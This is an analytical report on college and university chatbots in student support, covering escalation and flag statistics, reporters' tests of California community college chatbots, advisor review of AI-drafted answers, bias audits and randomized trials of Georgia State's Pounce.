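| San Francisco State, early 2024 | 1,700 messages | 9 "#help" requests | How many students accepted a wrong answer or gave up |
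| University of Hawaiʻi, August 1 to December 10, 2025 | 72,089 texts | 2,533 students flagged | How soon staff replied and what happened next |
| University of Hawaiʻi, early 2026 | Roughly 30,000 texts | 1,924 students flagged | The same |
| A CollegeVine customer, 2026 | 866 emails | 17% | Whether the other replies were correct |

The Georgia State figure comes from the trial of Pounce. Campus Technology's *Using AI Chatbots to Freeze 'Summer Melt' in Higher Ed* reports that less than 1 percent of student messages required the attention of the university's staff, and that Pounce or staff at AdmitHub, the supplier, handled the rest. The figure therefore shows how little work fell on Georgia State, which matters to a university deciding whether it can afford a chatbot, but it doesn't show how well the software worked without human help.

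More detailed records from the trial give a slightly higher rate. The average student sent about 14 messages, of which 1.4 percent (0.19 per student) needed a staff response. But most of the messages were probably replies to Pounce's prompts, since the average student received only about 1.6 automatic answers to questions. Of the messages that were answered either automatically or by staff, roughly 11 percent went to staff. Overall, 13.5 percent of students sent at least one message that needed a staff response.

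This probably explains much of the gap between Georgia State and newer services. CollegeVine's (2026) 17 percent rate comes from a university where its chatbot answered emails, and most emails to a help service contain a question. UCF's *Enhancing Student Support* reports that the University of Central Florida's chatbot resolves 85 percent of queries without staff, leaving 15 percent. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that either chatbot is worse than Pounce.

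A member of the San Francisco State team said there were only nine requests for help because the chatbot was answering pretty well. That may be true, but the chatbot showed students the "#help" option when it had low confidence in an answer, so a wrong answer given with high confidence would not have prompted them to use it.

Two chatbots that each receive 1,700 questions and pass nine to staff would have identical escalation logs, even if one answered 1 percent of the rest wrongly (17 answers) and the other 15 percent (about 254). Staff could tell the chatbots apart by checking a random 200 answers from each, expecting about two errors in the first sample and 30 in the second. A college can also quickly reduce its escalation rate by lowering the confidence threshold, which would make the figures look better while students received more wrong answers.

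### Flags and hours saved in Hawaiʻi

Hawaiʻi's chatbots answered 4,294 questions without staff in the autumn and automatically connected students to campus resources 5,554 times, according to the University of Hawaiʻi's *UH AI chatbots transforming student support* (2026). The university doesn't say how many questions the chatbots failed to answer, so these numbers don't give an escalation rate for questions. Many of the 2,533 flags probably concerned ordinary difficulties, since the autumn check-ins also found 251 students who were struggling to feel they belonged and 389 who weren't enjoying their classes.

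The University of Hawaiʻi's *UH AI chatbots drive early intervention* (2026) reports more than 3,000 automatic connections and more than 1,900 questions answered since January. The chatbots flagged about one student for every 16 texts, compared with one for every 28 in the autumn. The counts don't show why the rate rose. Students may have had a harder term, or the university may have asked different questions or flagged milder replies.

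Flags also depend on students answering the chatbot's check-ins. Although 94 percent had opted in, only 51 percent had engaged with a chatbot. At the Hilo campus, where the chatbot had flagged 292 students by December, two first-year students told the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (*UH calls on colorful cast of AI chatbots*, 2026) that they had never heard of it. A Hilo official said students share much more with the chatbot than with a human. If so, staff may learn of problems they would otherwise miss among the students who do reply.

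The 357 hours saved in the autumn imply about five minutes saved per question, and the figures for early 2026 fit the same rate. The university reports 165 hours saved and "more than 1,900" questions for that period, and 165 hours at five minutes each would be 1,980 questions. The five minutes is probably an assumption, since a measured average would be unlikely to come out the same both times.

Mainstay's *More time for high impact* instead uses two minutes per reply for Ocean County College in New Jersey. At that rate, Hawaiʻi's autumn saving would fall to 143 hours. The Ocean County calculation is itself doubtful, because 14,000 answers at two minutes each would come to 467 hours, or nearly twelve working weeks, while Mainstay claims six.

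The hours saved also exclude the time staff spend responding to flags. Spending eight and a half minutes on each of the 2,533 students flagged in the autumn would use up all 357 hours, and a useful conversation with a student in difficulty often takes longer. This extra work isn't necessarily a fault, since finding these students is one purpose of the system. UH Hilo (2025) puts the EdSights contract at $1.8 million over five years, or $360,000 a year. Spread evenly from August to March, that would be about $460 for each hour saved. The chatbots would be hard to justify as a way of saving time, so their value depends mainly on whether the students they identify get help.

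### Figures that would measure oversight

A university could judge its escalation much better with four kinds of figures:

- the share of conversations left with the chatbot that should have gone to a person
- the share of escalations that staff considered unnecessary
- the time from a student's message to the first reply from a person, including messages that never got one
- what happened to students after an escalation or a flag

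To find missed cases, staff have to read conversations that the software did not escalate. A random sample works well for finding common errors but poorly for rare, serious ones. If Hawaiʻi's staff read 500 of the 72,089 autumn texts and found no missed case, the true rate could still be about 0.6 percent, or more than 400 texts. Staff could also read messages that the software almost flagged, and check whether students who withdrew or sought urgent help had first told the chatbot about their problems. Reviewers would need permission and a good reason to read such conversations.

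Missed cases and unnecessary escalations are best considered together, because a university can nearly always reduce one by accepting more of the other. If a chatbot flagged every student who wrote to it, it would miss none of them, but staff would not know whom to call first.

Response times should start when the student sends her message and end when a person replies, not when an email reaches an inbox. An average could hide the worst delays, so the university should also report the slowest tenth and separate nights and weekends from office hours. Xavier University's alert system for faculty and staff isn't a chatbot, but it is a useful precedent. For each type of alert, Xavier names who must respond, what they should do and whether the student gets an automatic notice. A success coach, for example, has two business days to contact the student. That would be far too slow for an emergency,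 but it gives managers a deadline to check responses against.

Outcomes are the hardest to interpret. The College of Charleston's chatbot asked students whether they would return in the autumn of 2024. Of those it flagged as hesitant, 46 percent re-enrolled, and EdSights' *College of Charleston Case Study* credits personal follow-up and connections to resources. Some of them would have come back anyway, and the figure doesn't show how many. If a college has more non-urgent flags than staff can handle in a week, it could choose at random whom to contact first, then compare the registration rates of the students contacted and those still waiting at the end of that week.

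## Outside tests of college chatbots in service

A log can show that a student asked when the financial aid office opens, but not whether the answer was correct. Someone has to ask the chatbot and check its reply. Reporters from The Markup, an investigative newsroom, and its parent organization, CalMatters, tested the chatbots of California community colleges this way and published their findings in March 2026.

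### What the reporters found

The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* focuses on three colleges. The chatbots generally answered common questions quickly and accurately but were less consistent with specific ones. When reporters asked East Los Angeles College's chatbot for the current president, it named Alberto Román, who had left in 2025 to become chancellor of the district. It also gave the wrong hours and dates for the financial aid office. That error matters more, because a student might take time off work to visit the office when it is closed.

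Fresno City College's chatbot, Sam the Ram, often failed to direct students to the right office and sometimes gave wrong locations and hours. Reanna Carlson, vice president of the student government, got accurate information about free food at the campus pantry only when she mistyped her question. Reporters repeated the test several times and got the same result.

Santa Monica College's chatbot answered most questions well, but when reporters first asked about mental health counseling, it didn't mention the campus's Center for Wellness and Wellbeing. The chatbot now mentions the center.

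### "Do I need a Social Security number to enroll?"

Many people who lack a Social Security number are immigrants without legal status, so a student who asks this seemingly routine question about a form may be trying to find out whether she can go to college at all.

East Los Angeles College's chatbot didn't answer the question in either language the reporters tried. In English, it discussed financial aid. In Spanish, which it is supposed to support, it told the user to visit the registrar's office to update her Social Security number. The Spanish reply is worse because it assumes she has a number and sends her to discuss it with an official. She could easily conclude that she can't enroll. Fresno's chatbot had similar problems.

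A correct answer starts with "no", applicants don't need a Social Security number. *DRC Getting Started at LAVC* says this about Los Angeles Valley College, which is in the same district as East Los Angeles College. Applicants there can instead enter an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), or tick a box to show that they have neither number or prefer not to give one. Fullerton College tells students that they don't need a number to get started and that reporting one is optional.

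After applying, new students and some returning ones must also prove their identity before they can enroll in classes, according to East Los Angeles College's *Welcome to the Online Application at ELAC*. A chatbot that answered only "no" would leave out this step. Not giving a Social Security number or tax identification number can also have consequences later. Sacramento City College asks undocumented applicants who gave neither to complete an extra form, and according to Hancock College's *Providing your Social Security Number or Tax Identification Number*, students need one of the two to claim a federal tax credit for education costs.

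A chatbot that discusses financial aid has to name the right form. California Community Colleges' *We support undocumented students* directs eligible undocumented students to the California Dream Act Application instead of the federal aid form. The page also promises that colleges will "NEVER" share students' information with the federal government. But Hancock College explains that federal rules require colleges to report most students' names, addresses and taxpayer numbers to the Internal Revenue Service. A chatbot that repeated the promise would quote an official page accurately but give a frightened student a false assurance. Fullerton College's wording is safer because it says the college may release data under a court order or where the law requires it.

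Official pages also disagree about students with Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a federal program that lets some people brought to the country as children work legally and get a Social Security number. Long Beach City College's *Undocumented Student* tells them to leave the number off their application, while Skyline College's *Undocumented Student Admission* tells them to enter it. The state's four-year universities have their own rules. San José State University's *Future UndocuSpartans* says that applicants who have a number through a work permit must give it, and CSUN's *Use of Social Security Number* cites state regulations and federal tax law for the requirement. A chatbot that searched all these pages could give a community college applicant a university's rule.

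The best reply would probably tell her that she can apply without a number, explain the identity check and give contact details for someone who helps undocumented students. Every college in the Los Angeles district has a Dream Resource Center for them, and Los Angeles Trade-Tech College publishes the phone number and email address of the one at East Los Angeles. Fresno City College has a similar office. The chatbot should give these details to everyone who asks, without first asking about immigration status, because the answer would be in the transcript.

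### Where the errors came from

The Los Angeles district uses a library of approved answers. Betsy Regalado, an associate vice chancellor, told The Markup that staff at each of the nine colleges help maintain it and review it at least once or twice a year. If a fact changes at a random time between reviews six months apart, the old answer will stay in the library for three months on average. With yearly reviews, the average is six months. This delay probably explains why the chatbot named the wrong president and may explain why it gave the wrong office hours.

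Regalado said that people whose questions aren't in the library get no answer or an inaccurate one. But a missing entry doesn't fully explain the replies about Social Security numbers, because the program should have sent a fallback reply when no entry fitted the question. Instead, it seems to have made a matching error, picking answers on other subjects that shared some words with the question. Fresno's chatbot, also supplied by Gravyty, had trouble with the same question. That suggests a fault in the shared software or in shared ready-made answers, although both colleges could also have neglected the topic.

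The pantry error is easier to diagnose. The mistyped question produced the correct information, so the chatbot must have had access to it, and adding another pantry entry might not have helped. Perhaps the correctly spelled question matched another answer more strongly, and the typo weakened that match. The reporters also noticed that the chatbot's "sources" button sometimes linked to the pantry even when the reply didn't mention it.

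At Santa Monica, the fault could have been in the website or in the search. The name "Center for Wellness and Wellbeing" contains neither "mental health" nor "counseling". California's community colleges also often use "counselor" to mean someone who helps students choose classes, as Los Angeles Valley College does on its page, so a search for "counseling" might find the wrong service. The Markup doesn't report what the college changed to correct the answer.

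District officials blame the chatbots' configuration and source material rather than the technology itself. That explanation is reasonable for the outdated name given for a president, but less convincing for the error about the pantry, because the information was available and the software failed to use it.

### A library or the college's website

Santa Monica College also started with a library before it moved to a generative chatbot that uses ChatGPT and reads the college's website. Staff regularly update the site, so one correction reaches both people who browse it and people who ask the chatbot. Esau Tovar, the dean of enrollment services, said the college prefers "good answers with fewer errors" to "great answers with potentially more errors".

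Santa Monica's better results are some evidence for its approach, but the approach may explain only part of the difference. Santa Monica is a single college with one website to maintain, while Los Angeles has nine colleges, and the two districts use different suppliers. The article also doesn't show that reporters put the same questions to both chatbots.

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), has compared the two designs on one campus. According to UCLA's *AI in Action*, accuracy rose from 62.83 percent to 82.04 percent when the university replaced a manually updated library with a generative pilot. UCLA doesn't explain how it measured accuracy. If the second figure is right and applies to all 9,500 questions in the pilot, about 1,700 of them got a faulty answer. UCLA has since launched another generative chatbot, BruinChat, and presents it as a way to eliminate manual updates,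 although Santa Monica's experience suggests that somebody still has to maintain the pages.

New York City's chatbot for business owners shows that a tool based on official pages can fail badly. The city launched it in 2023 as part of MyCity, an overhaul of its digital services, and promised trusted information from more than 2,000 web pages, according to THE CITY (2024). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts tests from 2024 in which the chatbot said that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which were illegal. It also failed to give the minimum wage. The city added disclaimers and improved some answers, but a new mayor called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by February 4, 2026.

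The Los Angeles district plans to replace its library with a tool from Gravyty that reads both college websites and outside ones. East Los Angeles student Pablo Aguirre told The Markup that some pages on his college's site don't work and that he had trouble finding where to sign up for a state program for disadvantaged students. A chatbot that reads the site might find the right page faster than he could, but it can't supply information the site lacks. Reading outside websites adds a risk for questions whose answers depend on the institution, like the one about Social Security numbers.

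### What the colleges pay

Three districts told the reporters that they pay between about $151,000 and nearly $500,000 a year. Board documents and officials' estimates of use allow a rough comparison of costs:

| District | Contract | Monthly use | Approximate cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (nine colleges) | About $3.8 million from 2021 to 2029 | 5,000 to 7,000 interactions | $6 to $8 |
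| State Center (includes Fresno City College) | Nearly $870,000 over three years | 5,000 interactions | Just under $5 |
| Santa Monica (one college) | $57,000 a year | 4,000 conversations | $1.20 |

The last column assumes that each district spends evenly over its contract, which runs eight years for Los Angeles. It overstates the cost of State Center's chatbot, because that contract also pays for live chat and text messages from staff. The districts may count interactions and conversations differently. Even so, the gap between Los Angeles and Santa Monica is large, and the cheaper chatbot did better in the reporters' test.

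The colleges defend the spending by pointing to heavy use and round-the-clock service. Tovar said that the chatbot helps international students while they are abroad and that staff would cost significantly more. The cost argument is convincing for Santa Monica. If an hour of staff time costs $40 including benefits, $1.20 pays for less than two minutes. In Los Angeles, $6 to $8 pays for nine to twelve minutes, long enough for a person to answer many simple questions. A night shift would still be expensive, since the college would have to pay staff even when nobody called.

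Regalado said her district would continue to support the chatbot as long as people used it heavily. But that use could include conversations like the one in which Aguirre asked about financial aid and gave up when the chatbot kept asking him questions. Bryan Hartanto, an international student at Santa Monica, finds his college's newer chatbot a useful starting point, but he would still ask a person about anything that could affect his visa.

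The Los Angeles district expected to start switching over as early as late spring 2026, at no extra cost under its existing contract. By early October, nobody appears to have published a report that the switch had happened or results from a repeat of the reporters' test.

### A better test

The reporters showed that students could get these wrong answers, which is enough for a college to start fixing them. Their test can't show how common such answers are, because the article doesn't say how many questions they asked or how they chose them, and reporters looking for faults will try questions that seem likely to expose some.

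An independent team could estimate a chatbot's error rate by testing it on a random sample of real questions from a college's logs, after the college had removed personal details. With 200 questions, a reasonable sample size, a measured error rate of 15 percent would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The logs leave out students who avoid the chatbot, so the team should add questions from front desks and student forums. Rare but serious questions, such as those about immigration or losing a grant, need to be sampled and scored separately.

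The pantry error shows why the team should ask each question in several ways, including some with typing errors. Suppose the team words each question five ways and the chatbot answers four of the five correctly. Its average accuracy is 80 percent, but it answers none of the questions reliably. The report should therefore also give the share of questions that the chatbot got right in every wording. With a generative chatbot, the team should also repeat some wordings exactly, because the reply can change.

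East Los Angeles College's chatbot is advertised as supporting Chinese and Vietnamese as well as English and Spanish. Asking it the same questions in every language would show whether some students get worse answers than others. Fluent speakers should write the questions as students would, since the software may match a formal translation more easily.

The content owner for each subject should write down the correct answer before anyone sees the chatbot's reply. For the Social Security question, the admissions office should do this with the Dream Resource Center. Graders should mark each reply as correct, incomplete, wrong or a useful referral, and give more weight to errors that could cost a student money or discourage her from applying. Because an office might grade its own answers leniently, someone from outside should grade a share of the replies independently. The team should also ask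 staff some of the questions by phone, since they make mistakes too.

Asking 200 questions in five wordings and four languages would produce 4,000 replies for each college, which would take about 67 hours to grade once at a minute each. The team could reduce this by testing only 50 of the questions in all four languages. It should also keep some questions secret for a later test, because a college that corrects only the published failures would do well on the same questions without otherwise improving its chatbot. Santa Monica's answer about counseling improved after the reporters asked about it.

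## Studies in which advisors judge or review AI answers

Pre-delivery review checks a reply before the student sees it, whereas logs and outside tests reveal a wrong answer only after students could have acted on it. The idea is older than ChatGPT. Campus Technology's *Penn State World Campus Taps Google Cloud to Build Virtual Advising Assistant* (2019) describes a planned program that would scan students' emails for key phrases and find material for advisers to send.

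*AdvisingWise* (Jiang, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system from Tufts University that drafts answers for graduate students in computer science. The team later renamed it AdvisorX. It runs on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

### From a student's message to a draft

Suppose a student writes, "I got a C+ in algorithms, what now?" AdvisorX handles her message in steps, each of which gives a language model a different task. The first step picks out academic details, here the course and the grade, and stores them in her profile. The second rewrites her question so that it makes sense without the rest of the conversation. The third checks whether the question is about advising, and if it isn't, the process stops.

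Next, the program works out what information is missing, then looks for it in the university's documents, in a course database or on the web, or asks the student. It can go through these two steps up to four times. It then writes a draft and checks it.

The advisor receives the draft with a short summary and a list of sources, including page numbers or links. If the official documents don't fully answer the question, a note that only the advisor sees explains what is missing. The advisor can send the draft unchanged or edit it first.

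The page numbers make checking much quicker, but the advisor's notification shows the rewritten question instead of the student's own words. If the student had added that she wasn't sleeping, a rewrite that kept only the academic question would remove what an advisor most needs to see. Showing the original message next to the rewritten one would solve this.

An expert marked the program's answers to 20 questions but couldn't determine the correct answer to one question. Of the other 19 answers, 16 scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy. With so few questions, the true share of accurate answers could be anywhere from about 60 to 97 percent. In one of the three failures, the program rejected a question as off-topic even though the handbook contains the answer. In another, it said little more than that the handbook gave no explicit guidance. In the third, it gave misleading information, along with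 a warning that it was uncertain.

Jiang and colleagues also compared their repeated search with ordinary RAG, using a language model as the judge. They report a 3 to 1 preference for their method, but this is based on only eight comparisons, six of which it won. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 29 percent of the time.

### What eight advisors thought of the drafts

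Four staff advisors and four faculty advisors, all from the computer science department, read drafts for four invented scenarios. They rated each draft's accuracy from 1 to 5, and also rated how willing they would be to let the program answer the question alone.

| Type of question | Accuracy | Willingness to delegate (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| The handbook states the answer | All eight judged the draft accurate (mean 4.38) | 4.12 |
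| The handbook needs interpreting (a student with a failing grade) | Mostly 4; one advisor gave 1 | 2.88 |
| The handbook doesn't cover the topic | Most trusted the draft because it admitted the gap | 3.88 |
| The answer depends on the student's record | Mostly 4 or 5; one advisor gave 2 | 3.62 |

With eight advisors, small differences between these averages mean little. The gap between 3.88 and 3.62 is two rating points in total, which could come from a single advisor. The gap between 4.12 and 2.88 is ten points, so it is harder to dismiss.

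The accuracy column records advisors' judgments of whether the drafts were correct. Jiang and colleagues call these ratings perceived accuracy because some of the advisors, particularly faculty, didn't know the university's detailed rules well. This is also a problem for pre-delivery review, since a professor who doesn't know a rule can catch a mistake only by opening the source.

For the question about a student's record, three of the eight advisors worried that students would give incomplete or inaccurate details. They suggested connecting the program to student records or asking for a transcript. Either would probably improve the answers, but connecting the program to records would remove the protection that the University of Notre Dame gets by denying departments' chatbots access to student records.

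### The student with a failing grade

In the second scenario, the C+ counted as a failing grade. Most advisors accepted the draft's explanation of the rules, but most were neutral about delegating the question or opposed to it. They said that a failing grade often results from illness, family trouble or some other problem, and the draft included no questions about these. One advisor found the tone too flat and wanted more urgency. Another would have first checked that the student was okay.

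One faculty advisor also considered a long answer a warning sign, saying that if a reply needs five or six nuanced points, the student should already be talking to an advisor.

A confidence threshold wouldn't flag this case, because the program could send a reply with a 99 percent confidence score on the rules even though the advisors thought a person should write it. A university that agreed with them would need a separate rule based on the subject, such as sending any question about a failing grade to an advisor.

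However, the study asked only advisors. A student who sees her grade on a Friday night might prefer to get the correct rules immediately and a call on Monday. Advisors also have their own reasons for wanting these conversations. One professor said that advising meetings were the only way to get undergraduates to talk to faculty, and feared losing the meetings. The concern is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the student is better off waiting for the rules. The program could send the rules immediately and also alert the advisor, though the study didn't test this.

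### Refusals and hedged answers

When the handbook didn't cover a topic, the draft began with a statement of that fact, followed by related information. Most advisors would have preferred the statement alone. They feared that students would mistake the related information for an answer, and one complained that it didn't support the opening statement. Reviewers also have more to check when a draft includes extra text.

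Hedging caused a similar problem. One staff advisor gave the draft about the failing grade the lowest accuracy score because it used words such as "may", which the advisor took as incorrect information. Another advisor didn't object to the hedging, because people talk that way too.

The two advisors may both be right, because "may" can mean different things. "The department may grant an exception" is accurate if the department has discretion, and it becomes useful once the reply includes a contact. "This course may count" is much less useful if it only means the search found nothing. A reviewer can check the source to see which meaning applies, but a student may not think to do that.

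Students don't always welcome a chatbot's refusal to answer. In *Design and Evaluation of an AI Academic Advisor*, Almazrouei, Almazrouei and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot at Zayed University in the United Arab Emirates. It replied to students without an advisor's review, and some students listed answers such as "I don't know" among its limitations. A refusal would probably satisfy students and advisors better if the chatbot also passed the question to an advisor and told the student so.

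### Whether review saves time

Suppose an advisor takes 6 minutes to write a reply from scratch and 3 minutes to check a draft, and a quarter of drafts need another 4 minutes of editing. The average time with review is

3 + (0.25 × 4) = 4 minutes,

so review saves 2 minutes per reply. An advisor who answers 30 questions a day would save an hour. These figures are only an illustration, because the Tufts study collected ratings and comments, not timings. Fairly small changes can remove the saving:

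| Assumption | Writing alone | With review | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| Checking takes 5 minutes because the advisor has to look up the rule | 6 min | 6 min | None |
| Every draft needs editing | 6 min | 7 min | Loses 1 min |
| The advisor knows the answer, and the draft takes a minute to check and no editing | 0.5 min | 1 min | Loses 0.5 min |

The last row comes from a staff advisor's remark that she could answer a question about a deadline in 30 seconds but might get it from 100 students. Writing the replies would take 50 minutes, while checking 100 separate drafts at a minute each would take 100. Approving one answer for the chatbot to reuse, as in an approved-answer library, would be far quicker.

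Advisors could also spend the time they save answering more questions. If students sent 50 percent more messages because asking had become easier, the advisor in the original example would be as busy as before, although more students would get answers. Maintaining a chatbot also takes time, five hours a week by the University of Iowa's lowest estimate. A program that saves 2 minutes per reply would have to draft 150 replies a week to make up for that.

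Some of the advisors found checking drafts mentally demanding. One professor rated chatbots extremely useful for advising if advisors did not have to take part and students saw a warning about mistakes.

In their later account of AdvisorX, Jiang and colleagues suggest letting the program answer routine questions alone and saving review for cases in which advisors want to be involved. This is a sensible way to use advisors' time, but it provides considerably less oversight than the original design, in which an advisor approved every answer. It also leaves routine answers unchecked, and chatbots can get these wrong, as East Los Angeles College's did when it gave incorrect hours for the financial aid office.

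How much work this would save is unclear. Jiang and colleagues cite *Enhancing Academic Advising with AI Chatbots* (Shah, Yarger and Gamrat, 2025), which classified 40 percent of 52 common advising questions as requests for information. Some of the 52 are questions that the university recommends new students ask, and the percentage doesn't account for how often advisors receive each one. Requests for information could be a much larger share of advisors' messages if hundreds of students ask about the same deadline.

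### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

If 16 percent of drafts were wrong, roughly the share in the Tufts expert's test, and advisors caught four out of five of those, about 3 percent of replies would still reach students with a mistake. Students would have more reason to trust these replies because an advisor had approved them. In a busy week, an advisor could double the time saved by cutting each check from 3 minutes to 1, but would probably miss more errors.

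Better drafts could make reviewers less careful: an advisor who has approved 200 correct drafts in a row may barely read the next one. Jiang and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of how people monitor automated systems as evidence that people who watch a reliable system for long periods come to check it less carefully than they should.

In *AI-Augmented Advising*, Lekan and Pardos (2025) tested whether an AI recommendation sways advisors, though they didn't deliberately add mistakes to the AI's responses. They surveyed 33 undeclared students at the University of California, Berkeley, about their interests, favorite courses and career plans. GPT-4 then recommended one of 111 majors for each student and answered the student's questions. Twenty-five advisors did the same, each for one or two students. Some saw the AI's response before making their own recommendation, and others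 saw it afterwards.

Advisors who saw the AI's choice first agreed with it for 6 of 16 students (38 percent), compared with 5 of 17 (29 percent) for advisors who chose first. The difference was not statistically significant. A study would need more than 400 students in each group to reliably detect a true difference of nine percentage points, so this result gives almost no information about whether advisors are easily swayed by the AI.

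Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because there is no single correct major for a student. An advisor might change her mind because the AI reminded her of a good option. One advisor, who worked with students from another school, had not thought of bioengineering but said it was a good recommendation.

A direct test would put known mistakes into some drafts and count how many of those drafts advisors approved. The program would keep any approved draft with a planted mistake from reaching students. Advisors would know that the university ran such tests but not which drafts were part of them. A department could run this test during its normal work, ideally in a busy week, when missed errors are most likely. If advisors missed 5 of 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 49 percent, so the department would need to combine results from several weeks.

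### Helpful advice and correct advice

Lekan and Pardos found that advisors rated GPT-4's recommendations of majors 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness on average but agreed with only a third of them. The disagreements ranged from small ones, such as applied mathematics instead of mathematics, to large ones, such as astrophysics for a student whose advisor chose English. Only one advisor assessed each student, so the study doesn't show how often advisors would have agreed with each other.

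The helpfulness ratings seem to reflect the AI's explanation as much as its choice of major. In 16 of the 33 responses, advisors praised the AI's use of the student's details. In nine, they found it reductive or lacking nuance, and in nine they wanted it to ask the student more instead of telling her what to do. A well-argued case for the wrong major could mislead a student who reads it alone, though it can be useful to an advisor, who can compare it with other options.

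Developers of other prototypes have relied mainly on automatic scores. Tamascelli, Bunch and colleagues (2025), in *Academic Advising Chatbot Powered with AI Agent*, built ARGObot, which searches a student handbook and the web and can email a person for help. They report that ARGObot scored higher than their earlier version on every measure. Movidi and Russell (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, say that the test used 18 questions from the handbook and that ARGObot did not score higher on one of the five measures. Tamascelli and colleagues had switched from Google's Gemini 1 Pro to GPT-4, so the better scores might have come from the model rather than the added tools.

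Shah and colleagues compared 15 replies from Nittany Advisor, their prototype at Penn State, with the university's own published answers. The chatbot's replies averaged 2,323 characters and the official ones 487, and the similarity between them was 17.6 percent. Shah and colleagues interpret the low similarity as a sign of personalization and the length as a likely source of satisfaction. But a reply can also differ because it is wrong, and they didn't check for errors in this comparison. At Tufts, faculty advisors tended to find long drafts too wordy, while some staff advisors thought the extra information would help students.

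Movidi and Russell studied personalization more systematically with AIVisor, a prototype at the University of West Florida. They tested ten versions, some of which used the student's degree information, on 12 questions whose answers a faculty advisor had verified. One hundred simulated users asked the questions, and software scored the replies. One score, BERTScore, measures how close a reply is in meaning to the verified answer. It fell slightly with personalization, from 0.848 to 0.841.

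Movidi and Russell argue that this fall is an artifact, since a good personal answer should differ from a general one. They may be right, but only someone who knows the student's requirements could confirm it by reading the replies. They also conclude that personalization improved reasoning. Average faithfulness, which measures whether the retrieved passages support the reply, rose from 0.655 to 0.711. However, in the paper's main statistical model, the direct effects of personalization on reasoning are negative, and gains appear only when it is combined with certain other instructions. The study therefore doesn't settle whether personalization makes advice better.

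Mi (2025) found in *SmartCourse* that a program gave more relevant recommendations when it could see the student's transcript and degree plan. The result is plausible, but the test used only 25 questions, and Mi devised the measures for it.

In the Zayed University pilot, 20 students used the chatbot for about ten minutes each and then filled in a survey. Almazrouei and colleagues conclude that students generally found it easy to use, but only eight of the 20 agreed that it was. Eight said they would use it again, three were neutral, and the other nine apparently would not. The researchers count the neutral answers with the positive ones to say that more than half had no negative attitude. The survey could not show whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

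Most of these prototypes used models that are now old, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. This improvement matters less for the Tufts advisors' reluctance to delegate the question about a failing grade, since most of them already thought the AI's draft answer was accurate.

### Whether advice changes with a student's background

Two students with the same grades and interests should get the same advice about requirements, whatever their names, sex or ethnicity. Owusu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* that biased replies about race, gender, income or disability could turn prospective students away. They set out to analyze and reduce such bias in a chatbot for the university's engineering programs.

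Lekan and Pardos found some evidence that students' personal details can change the advice. For the recommendations that advisors saw, GPT-4 did not receive the student's gender, ethnicity or information on whether a parent had worked in science or technology. When the researchers added these details, the recommended major changed for 10 of the 33 students. For a Black woman, it changed from history to African American studies, though her advisor had chosen political science. For a Latina student, it changed from legal studies, which her advisor had also chosen, to data science.

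Overall agreement with advisors stayed at 33 percent because two recommendations changed to match the advisor's choice and two others stopped matching it. A university that tracked only average agreement would have missed that nearly a third of the students would have received different advice.

These changes don't prove discrimination. The researchers added several details at once, so the comparison can't show which ones mattered. A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, and without repeated runs, no one can tell how many recommendations would have changed anyway. The groups were also tiny, with only two Latino students in the whole sample.

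A proper audit would send the chatbot versions of the same question that differ in only one detail, such as the student's name, and repeat each version several times. Fifty questions, each sent ten times under each of four names, would produce 2,000 replies. The auditors could then check whether replies differed more between names than between repeats of the same version. They would need to score encouragement as well as facts, because a chatbot could give everyone the correct prerequisites for engineering but suggest an easier major more often to women.

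Some differences would be legitimate. A student who says she is the first in her family to attend college may want to hear about a program for first-generation students. But the chatbot should add that information to its normal answer, and it shouldn't suggest less demanding courses because of her background.

When advisors review AI drafts before students see them, the audit should cover both the drafts and the replies that advisors send. AdvisorX shows the advisor the student's name next to the question, so an advisor could correct a biased draft or add a bias that the draft didn't have. For routine questions, hiding the name until the advisor has approved the reply would reduce the risk of adding bias. If a student has a failing grade, however, the advisor would need to know who she is to call her.

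## Randomized trials of text-message chatbots

Advisors can judge whether a chatbot's answer looks right, but finding out whether the chatbot helped students requires looking at their later behavior. Simply comparing students who use a chatbot with students who don't is misleading, because those who reply to a chatbot are often the ones already keeping up with their work.

*Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026) compares the final grades of students who received a course chatbot's texts in two courses at Georgia State University. Among those who stayed in the course, students who replied at least once averaged about 80, while those who never replied averaged about 71. With dropouts included, the gap was about 11 points, even after the researchers adjusted for students' backgrounds.

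A randomized trial assigns students to the chatbot at random, so any differences between the two groups in motivation, money and preparation are due to chance. In the same two courses, students assigned to the chatbot scored only 1.8 points higher on average than those who weren't, and the true effect could be zero. About half of the assigned students ever replied to the chatbot. If only those students benefited, their average gain would be about 3.6 points, a third of the score gap between students who replied and the rest.

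The main results below count all students in their assigned groups, even those who ignored the texts or opted out. This keeps the groups comparable and shows what effect a university can expect if it turns the chatbot on for everyone.

### The summer before college

Georgia State's 2016 trial of Pounce covered 7,489 admitted students, of whom 3,745 got the chatbot. From April to August, Pounce texted them about tasks such as applying for financial aid, sending a final school transcript and submitting immunization records. It used the university's records, so students who had already applied for aid got no reminder about it.

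The gain of 3.3 percentage points in on-time enrollment applies only to the 1,948 students who had committed to Georgia State before the trial began. Among those without Pounce, 84.6 percent enrolled. The data are reasonably consistent with a true gain of about 0.2 to 6.4 points (the 95 percent confidence interval). Among the 5,541 students who hadn't committed, the estimated gain was 0.6 points, and the true gain could easily be zero. Many of them probably planned to go elsewhere, and a reminder about a transcript wouldn't have changed their minds.

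Among committed students, Pounce raised the share who sent a final transcript by about 4 percentage points and the share who completed loan counseling by about 6. It also lowered the share with an immunization hold on their registration by about 5 percentage points. Unfinished tasks like these can stop a student from enrolling, so the results help explain the rise in enrollment.

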